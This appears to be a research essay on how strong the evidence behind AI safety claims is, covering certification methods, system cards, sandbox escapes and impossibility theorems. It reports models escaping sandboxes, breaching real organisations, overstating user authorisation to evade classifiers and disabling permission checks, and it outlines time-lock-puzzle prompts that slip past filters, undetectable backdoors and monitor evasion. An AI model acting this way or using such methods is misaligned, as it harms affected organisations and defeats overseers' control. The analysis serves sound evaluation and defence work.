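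Cheng and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and kept 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. They measured the 1.2 percent rate in tests, while the certificate covers only attacks that stay within its limit on token changes.

Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses, has a certificate that assumes a hostile prompt always stops working once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. It instead assumes that the altered prompts fail with a high probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but an attacker can make it false by finding a kind of prompt that more often still works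 after the changes.

Direct analysis of a language model's weights has covered much smaller changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. With changes limited to 0.002, the method verified 40 percent of the samples. It falls short of a full proof because it relies on a safety margin that the researchers chose when smaller margins produced some false results. Changes this small may not correspond to any text a user could type.

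#### A limit that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that limits the output instead of restricting the prompt. It adds a small guide model trained only on text about the intended subject, such as medicine. The main model proposes a response, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability of writing it isn't too far above the guide's. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer.

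Let y be a response of N tokens, G(y) the guide's probability of writing it, and k the tolerance per token. The system can accept y only if the main model's probability of writing it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T attempts, it follows that for every prompt x:

P(y given x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit. For a 100-token response with an average probability of 1 in 100 per token under the guide, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ when k = 5 and T = 1.

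The limit applies to only one exact response. An attacker who wants instructions will accept any wording, so the evaluator has to add up the limits for all the possible wordings. If each of the 100 tokens had four interchangeable options, there would be about 10⁶⁰ wordings. The sum of their limits would be far above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

This also affects which limit developers should choose. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system handling ten requests a second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to give a forbidden response no more than about once a year. That works for a single forbidden response, but for a list of 1,000 it would allow up to about 300 a year.

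The guarantee also makes the system less useful. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent on a medical benchmark. The score fell to 66.7 percent when the probability of each response in a test set of off-topic answers was limited to 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7 percent when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. The off-topic answers were about subjects such as geography, which are easy to distinguish from medicine. Emde and colleagues say the guide often couldn't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on topic but probably can't make its answers safe. It is a poor fit for the chat assistant, which has to discuss chemistry without explaining how to make a nerve agent.

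### The specification problem

The rules for ACAS Xu refer to numbers that a computer can check, but "harmful" has no comparable definition for text. The claim about the chat assistant depends on the judgement of two chemists, who can't assess every response the model could write. A proof therefore has to replace their judgement with a criterion that a computer can evaluate, and it covers only that criterion.

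One way to define failure is to list forbidden responses. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can neither list all the forbidden responses nor describe the set precisely, so they use a finite collection of examples. The proof doesn't cover dangerous responses missing from that collection.

Another option is to let a classifier define harm. Suppose researchers proved that no prompt can make the assistant produce a response that the classifier flags. If the classifier misses 1 percent of dangerous responses, the proof does not rule those out, and an attacker can search for them.

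The set of inputs also has to be approximated. The sentence classifier in the verification competition works on 30 numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. Researchers altered and reworded each sentence, then drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but the box may miss paraphrases that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

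Harm can also depend on more than one response. An attacker might collect the steps for making a weapon in separate conversations, each of which would look harmless to a chemist. A proof about single responses would be correct but would not rule out this attack.

Specifications are easier to write for actions. The shop in the earlier example could prove that its payment software never refunds more than $50 without approval, whatever the assistant writes. The software enforces the limit, so the guarantee covers every prompt and the shop doesn't need to analyze the language model.

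### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems. It calls for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Developers would have to provide such guarantees for systems above some level of risk or capability. It argues that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as today's infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict.

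For example, the specification for a heating controller might require the temperature to stay within 3 degrees of its target. In the world model, the controller halves any deviation each minute, and outside disturbances add at most 1 degree. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, and the same holds for every minute after that. This proves that the controller meets the specification for every sequence of disturbances in the model.

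The British research funder ARIA has backed this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, launched by David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, addresses several difficulties with the approach.

One problem is that the world model may be wrong. If an open door adds 3 degrees in a minute, the deviation could reach 4 degrees even though the proof contains no mistake. Ammann wants models that represent uncertainty about the world, along with monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. These would help when the system has time to react, but they would help less with the chat assistant, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of what people will do with the text they read.

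Proofs about large networks are also hard to find. Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates that a small, trusted program can check, since checking often takes much less computation than searching. Results from the verification competition are somewhat encouraging. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was written with an AI coding assistant over two months, settled 3,108 problems and had no recorded incorrect answers. But people had already written the specifications for the competition's problems.

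Ammann acknowledges that as verification improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme is therefore developing ways to find counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and to let the people affected help decide which risks are acceptable. These methods may catch mistakes in a specification, but they can't prove that it captures everything people care about.

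#### What became of ARIA's programme

The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its output. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely and has shifted the focus to making society more resilient.

Faster progress in AI also changed the programme's plans. ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine-learning methods because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without its help. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids.

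According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has £59 million and focuses on cybersecurity. Eight projects sharing £22 million will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA also says that events have disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can run such a model without it.

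Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Its cybersecurity projects could produce worst-case guarantees about what an AI agent can reach or change. An agent proven unable to leave its container could still send harmful text through any channel that the container leaves open.

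## Which standard published frontier evaluations meet

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they concluded. Few of the main safety claims in recent cards fully meet either standard. Most are averages over a difficult set of tests, null results from a search, or expert judgements about what a model cannot do. The claims closest to average-case assurance come from monitoring real use. None comes close to ruling out that a user could type an input that causes a serious failure.

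Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model offered with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic upgraded Fable and Mythos on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some of the test results, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the upgrade's system card at length.

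The table compares claims from these documents with results from METR, AISI and Gray Swan.

| Claim | Evidence | Trial and denominator | Standard met | What a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Fable 5.1 and Anthropic on Opus 5.5: no critical-severity jailbreak found | Attempts to get past the safeguards | A search campaign; no number in the executive summaries | Neither (null result) | The testers' hours, access and skill, and how often they find known jailbreaks |
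| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions | Monitoring of internal use | One completion; no total in the executive summary | Close to average-case, for internal use only | The monitor's detection rate, and evidence that public use is similar |
| Help Net Security: Mythos 5.2 went outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Simulated tasks | One scenario; more than 1,800 | Average over hard tests | The rate on ordinary tasks, or a search for the worst scenario |
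| AISI: GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs | Simulated runs with cyber classifiers off | One run | Average over hard tests | The same test with every safeguard on |
| Gray Swan: attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3% of the time | Instructions hidden in content | Up to 15 attempts | Average over attacks | Longer campaigns that adapt to the model |
| Anthropic, quoted by thezvi: Mythos 5.2 cannot replace rare weapons experts | Two exercises with 16 participants each | One report | Neither (judgement from a small sample) | More teams, more time and a pass mark set in advance |
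| Anthropic, quoted by thezvi: Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace of its AI research | Estimated speed-up of 1.88 | None, because the quantity is a speed | Neither | An upper confidence limit below 2 |
| METR, quoted by thezvi: Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate Anthropic's AI research | Tests and information from Anthropic | None | Neither (expert judgement) | A stated probability, and tasks that would reveal the ability |

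### Searches for jailbreaks

Anthropic says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak in either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This could be true however briefly Anthropic searched, and it doesn't rule out jailbreaks that Anthropic rates below critical. FAR.AI tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, which is some independent support, but it did not adapt its attacks to the model.

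Anthropic could make the claim more informative without changing the safeguards. It could give testers an older version of its filters that is vulnerable to a jailbreak it has since fixed, without telling them what the jailbreak is, and publish how often they find it. This would be a positive control that uses a real flaw instead of a planted one, and it would give readers some idea of what the search could find.

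Anthropic also relies on what it calls a wider safety margin. Its filters for Fable 5.1 deliberately block some harmless and borderline requests, so an attacker has to make a dangerous request look more innocent to get it past them. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the worst case, but the company would need to measure attackers' effort with and without the margin to show how much it helps.

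Help Net Security reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer filter blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

These claims need different evidence, because the number of blocks depends mostly on ordinary users and robustness is about the few who try to bypass the filters. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 10 of them attacks, and the new filters block 450. Even if the new filters let all 10 attacks through, that would explain only 10 of the 550 fewer blocks. A count of blocks therefore cannot show whether the filters became more accurate or merely weaker. To support the claim of equal robustness, testers would have to attack both versions with similar effort and find jailbreaks at about the same rate.

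### Averages over difficult tests

To test whether its models stay within their limits, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
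|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the last two models could easily be. A rate of 3.1 percent in 1,800 scenarios is about 56 scenarios, and even if the scenarios are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.0 percent.

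Mythos 5.2 would probably escape much less often in ordinary use, where most tasks don't require escaping and the sandbox is stronger. But anyone who gave it impossible tasks all day would see escapes regularly. At 3.1 percent a run, the chance of at least one escape in 100 independent runs is about 96 percent. The average could also hide a few scenarios in which the model escapes every time. Anthropic could look for these by running each scenario repeatedly and then varying those with the highest escape rates.

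AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra is also an average over test runs. In 29.2 percent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in five runs would be about 82 percent. The result is not a forecast of how often the public version would attack someone, but it is enough to refute a claim that the underlying model always stays within its task.

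The precision of such a figure depends on the number of runs. Seven attacks in 24 runs and 70 in 240 both come to 29.2 percent. The 95 percent interval would be about 13 to 51 percent in the first case and 24 to 35 percent in the second.

Developers also test models without some of their safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 this way as a coding and computer-use agent, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of attacks that the filters miss gives the combined failure rate only if both were measured on the same attacks. A filter that misses 1 percent of typical attacks may miss far more of the ones that the model doesn't refuse.

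Readers can also misread these averages by comparing figures based on different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that Anthropic's card for the older Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates from automated campaigns of 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a campaign of 200 would succeed about 87 percent of the time. One developer could therefore report 1 percent per attempt and another 87 percent per campaign for equally secure models.

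A rate can also depend on instructions that users never see. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. A company that builds a product on the model may write different instructions, so it can't assume that the better rate applies to its product.

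#### When a bad result does not count

In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign. Its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with dangerous ability, specifically its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appears saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for it to distinguish them.

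This is a fair reason for doubt. But if simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, a low score on the same test would also have been weak evidence of safety, unless Anthropic has reason to think simulated people are easier to persuade than real ones. Developers can avoid much of this problem by deciding before a test what they will conclude from each possible score.

### Monitoring real use

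Anthropic's strongest average-case evidence comes from its own use of Mythos 5.1 before release. Monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says these events occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

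The inputs came from real work, so Anthropic did not have to guess what people would ask. The number of trials is also unlikely to be the main weakness. By the rule of three, about 30,000 completions without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.01 percent. A large company could easily run more completions than that, although it would need more if it had seen failures.

The choice of trial, such as a single completion or a whole task, matters more. If an agent produced 200 completions per task and each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of a violation, about 2 percent of tasks would include one. The share would be lower if the same number of violations were concentrated in a few tasks. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised for a day would need the rate per task.

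The published rate also counts only the violations the monitor caught. If it caught half of all violations, the true rate would be up to 0.02 percent. Anthropic says the same monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-running deception, but a model would try to hide these, so the monitor may detect them less reliably than a clumsy workaround.

Other results in the same card strengthen this concern. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also tested whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that could do this well might take a harmful action too rarely for it to show up in a sample.

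Employees' use is a poor stand-in for public use in at least one respect, because few employees are trying to turn the model against their own company. The monitoring therefore supports an average-case claim about internal use. The public service would need a separate one, since some of its users are hostile.

### Judgements about what a model cannot do

Anthropic classes its recent models as CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the rare experts who are the limiting factor in developing new weapons. A claim that a model lacks such an ability resembles a worst-case claim, because it would be false if any group within the threat model found a way to elicit that ability.

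The evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from experts working on two stand-in problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to passages thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants on the first and 14 of 16 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

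This is good evidence that the model speeds up research and makes serious mistakes, but weaker evidence about the best that anyone could achieve with it. Even if all 32 participants had submitted separate reports and none had been highly feasible, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such attempts that succeed would be about 9 percent. Some participants worked in teams, so there were fewer reports and the bound is higher. A determined group could also spend months on the problem instead of 16 hours.

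thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what score would have changed it. Without a published pass mark, each new model can do a little better than the last and still fall short of the threshold. He doubts that this method would reveal in advance when a model finally crosses it.

#### Whether AI doubles the pace of research

He disputes the decision on AI research itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling in the pace of its AI progress. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. For Mythos 5.2, it estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace.

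The interval includes 2, so the estimate doesn't rule out a doubling. In 32 of 100 refits of the calculation, the estimate was 2 or more. If we read that share as a 32 percent chance that the model meets the threshold, the odds are about 0.47. By Kaur's decision rule, Anthropic could then treat the model as below the threshold only if missing a real doubling were at most about twice as bad as declaring one too early. The share of refits isn't exactly a probability, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on how bad each mistake is.

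METR's evidence doesn't settle the matter. Shortly before the release, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, but this estimate was for a newer internal model. It also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. Full automation is a much higher bar than a doubling, so Anthropic could be right about full automation and still be wrong about the doubling.

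The day after the release, Anthropic updated the registration document for its planned share sale and said it had met the threshold after all. It based this claim on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. thezvi thinks the current model already meets the threshold.

### Risk arguments in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the company's evidence about misalignment in a structured argument with eight main claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

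Readers can reasonably attach very different numbers to these words. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 70 percent, the remaining risk is 0.3 percent. If the phrases mean 10 percent and 55 percent, it is 4.5 percent, 15 times as high. A developer could arguably call either figure "low", but a regulator might accept one and reject the other.

Four arguments support the first of these claims: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself, but together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were largely independent. If each cut the odds to a third of their previous value, four independent arguments would cut them to 1/81 of where they started. If all four relied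 on the same assumption, they might lower the odds little more than one would alone. The first and last probably overlap, since Anthropic has judged earlier models partly by similar assessments.

For each new model, Anthropic describes only what has changed in the argument. According to thezvi, the company said that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weakened some of the claims but left its conclusions intact, because several other reasons supported them. He largely accepts this but worries that the company could dismiss each small change in turn. Numerical estimates would show how small changes in risk add up. Five successive increases of 20 percent multiply a risk by about 2.5, but it could still be described as "low" each time.

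The Risk Report also helps readers check the argument by listing reasons it might fail. For example, models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and narrow forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. However, the argument's conclusion is a judgement about overall risk, so it doesn't meet either standard as defined here.

### Missing numerators and denominators

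Kaur checked nine public disclosures about frontier models for the most basic numbers. Only one result included both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. No document reported how strongly the trials depended on one another, so readers could not work out how much information even that result contained.

Kaur calls this review preliminary. It partly describes older practice because it includes Anthropic's card for Claude 2, and current cards are much longer. But as the table shows, some of the most important claims in current executive summaries have no denominator.

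Developers can report counts, as Anthropic does in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) when it says that the model succeeded 39 out of 40 times at reducing a web application's loading times. From this, a reader can calculate that the true success rate is probably between 87 and 99.9 percent. The post also says that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores yet on an alignment audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. These claims matter more than loading times, but the announcement itself gives no comparable counts for them.

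Exact reporting would sometimes help developers. If an unsafe model would fail 1 percent of the time, a clean run on AdvBench can lower the odds that a model is unsafe more than tenfold, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any in current system cards. If the harm rate of concern is one in 10,000, the developer can claim only an upper bound of one in 174, and Kaur thinks it should report that bound instead of saying that it saw no harmful outputs. When a harm is so rare that no test of a feasible size could settle the question, Kaur wants developers to admit this and name the other evidence they are relying on.

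Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and its external testers added independent judgement. More outside testing would not automatically solve the problem, because Kaur finds that METR and AISI, like Anthropic's own policy, focus more on whether results carry over to new kinds of prompt than on sample size or resemblance to real use. Independent evaluators could review the design of tests as well as run their own.

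### What developers' policies and the law require

The rules governing these documents don't require much more precision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing its findings. The thresholds describe abilities, such as replacing rare expert talent, so they concern the most that somebody could achieve with the model, which is closer to a worst case than to an average over ordinary users. But they don't specify a tolerated failure rate or a confidence level, so an evaluator cannot tell how strong the evidence must be.

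The threshold for AI research applies when Anthropic would "observe or expect" a specified acceleration. Including "expect" makes the rule more cautious, because the company must act on a forecast rather than wait for conclusive measurements. It also means the same measurements can support different decisions, depending on what the company expects.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High from Critical capability. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards that meet this standard even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

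"Sufficiently minimized" could refer to either standard. If risk means expected harm, a developer could meet the requirement with a low average failure rate. If it includes what a capable attacker could do, the developer would need evidence about the worst inputs. For the chat assistant, one person who endorses the phrase could accept 0.01 expected failures a year, while another could insist that no attacker with 1,000 attempts has more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for applying the phrase, but people interpreting it still have to choose which standard it means.

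In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to this document, the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A model could therefore pose an acceptable risk under one framework and require more work under the other, so a statement that it "passed" should specify which definition OpenAI used.

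The EU's requirement is more explicit about method. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so they cannot rely only on averages over ordinary traffic. Providers must search for failures and deal with those they find, but Article 55 does not set a failure rate they must rule out or a minimum search effort. A provider could therefore comply with a search that finds no failures but is only weak evidence that none exist.

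### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Events in July tested some of these judgements. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

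Calling a test environment isolated means claiming that nothing the model does will get it out, which is a worst-case claim. One escape was enough to refute it. A model that searches for ways to complete its task is, in effect, also searching for a counterexample. Thousands of runs in which models stayed inside would have been good evidence about a typical run but poor evidence about a model that had found an unknown flaw.

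Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 between the two disclosures. In it, the company said that it had assessed the earlier Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. By 1 September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

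The breaches don't prove that "very low" was wrong, because none of them was a catastrophe. They are also compatible with a low average failure rate, though a low average would not have made them less serious for the three organisations. If Anthropic had run 100,000 tests, three breaches would be a rate of 0.003 percent, below the 0.01 percent limit it later reported for workarounds in internal use.

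The way Anthropic discovered the breaches is a bigger problem for its other null results. The evidence was in its own transcripts, but its routine checks apparently missed all three incidents, and the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a special review. This shows that monitors can miss serious events in records that developers already hold, although three misses are compatible with a detection rate of up to 63 percent and so don't show that the checks were useless.

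Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests for Opus 5.5. The incident-based scenarios are valuable because developers know that such failures can happen, and a model that repeats one has not improved enough. Passing them is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may happen in a way that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test can be useful without meeting either standard. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Repeated failures of this kind are a reason to delay a release, even without a precise failure rate or a complete search. Passing the same tests would have been a much weaker reason to release the model.

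## Whether worst-case assurance can be had at all

Nobody can truthfully promise that a typical chat model will never write a particular response. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over all tokens j

An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, whatever the prompt. Every possible response, including complete instructions for making a nerve agent, therefore has some probability too.

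Developers can remove some of these possibilities. Many services discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, and greedy decoding, which Wu and Hilton used in their experiments, removes chance. But the response then depends entirely on the prompt, which an attacker can choose.

The softmax argument rules out a guarantee that a model will never give a particular response, but very little else. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and no score is more than 20 below the highest, every token has a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Any particular 100-token response then has a probability of at least about 10⁻¹³⁶⁹, a chance too small for any attacker to exploit.

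A worst-case claim about such a model therefore needs a limit above zero. The limit can apply to the probability of failure, as in the chat assistant's claim of 10⁻⁵ per attempt. It can apply to severity, so that some failures are possible but none causes more than a stated amount of harm. Or it can apply to an attacker's chance of success on a given budget, for example no more than 1 percent for anyone who spends less than $100,000.

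### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers rarer but may not remove the model's ability to give them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a suitable prompt can bring harmful answers back. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. If the two components give a text the probabilities P₋ and P₊, the model gives it the probability αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

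A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues like the bad component become:

new odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

An attacker can raise these odds with sentences that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one. If each sentence multiplies them by at least e^β on average, the number of sentences needed is at most about:

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

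ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. If α is one in a billion and β is 10, three sentences are enough to reduce the gap to 0.1. Training that made α a million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences.

Some common defences also do little in this model. A developer who picks the best-behaved of 1,000 responses adds only ln(1,000)/β, or about 0.7 of a sentence, to what the attacker has to write. Fixed instructions at the start of the conversation help in proportion to their length. The language model's own refusals also help, because they are the kind of text the good component produces, and the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

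Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy to show the bad side of traits such as agreeableness, then used text from the copy as prompts for the original. Their fitted values predicted that about three sentences would be needed, close to what they observed. The copy was only a stand-in for the bad component, and writing disagreeable sentences is much easier than giving correct instructions for a weapon.

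The theorem's strongest assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every prompt. Any model can be described as a mixture, and the softmax gives bad text some probability, but neither fact guarantees that the model has such a component. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, a prompt that only changes its manner would not give it that knowledge.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

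*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor. Anyone with the backdoor's key can then get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

One way to build the backdoor is to use digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The classifier behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the classifier treats differently from one without the backdoor, so years of testing could fail to reveal it.

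Inspecting a network's weights may not reveal a backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The company training the network follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

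This result limits general methods of certification. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and somebody could add an undetectable backdoor to them. A reliable verifier would have to reject the backdoored classifiers and nearly all the robust ones too, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. The verification tools described earlier are compatible with this result, since they prove properties of particular networks and can fail on others.

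### Requests that a filter cannot recognise

A related problem applies to filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will miss at least one harmful prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number r and keep the remainder after dividing by n, t times in a row. The maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. With n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and leave a remainder of 16. The maker divides that exponent by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and uses the remainder, 24, as the exponent instead. Dividing 2²⁴ by 55 also leaves 16. If t were a trillion and n had several hundred digits, the maker would still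 need only a few thousand multiplications.

An attacker can hide a request in this way:

1. He encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. He uses them in place of the random numbers with which an ordinary language model would write a harmless prompt.
3. The target model works out which digits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

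A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model would fail. Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for output filters, in cases where judging whether a response is harmful takes too much computation.

The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof is contrived, because it decodes hidden messages and obeys them. It responds that attacks in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used them, and cites the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. This is a good reason not to trust a filter merely because nobody has broken it. But the theorem shows only that every filter fails for some model, so it does not prove that the filters on today's models must fail.

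### Restricted systems and inputs

Each theorem has conditions that a developer may be able to avoid by restricting the system.

| Result | Main conditions | What may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | The bad component remains after training and stays bad under every prompt; the attacker can write a long enough prompt | Models that never learned the behaviour; very short prompts; methods that control the model's activations while it runs |
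| Goldwasser and colleagues | A malicious trainer; inputs with room for hidden changes | Training that outsiders can verify; random noise that disrupts the hidden changes; input sets small enough to test completely |
| Ball and colleagues | A model that can decode hidden requests; many possible harmless prompts | Filters that use the model's internals or match its computing power; a short menu of prompts; outputs whose harm is easy to judge |

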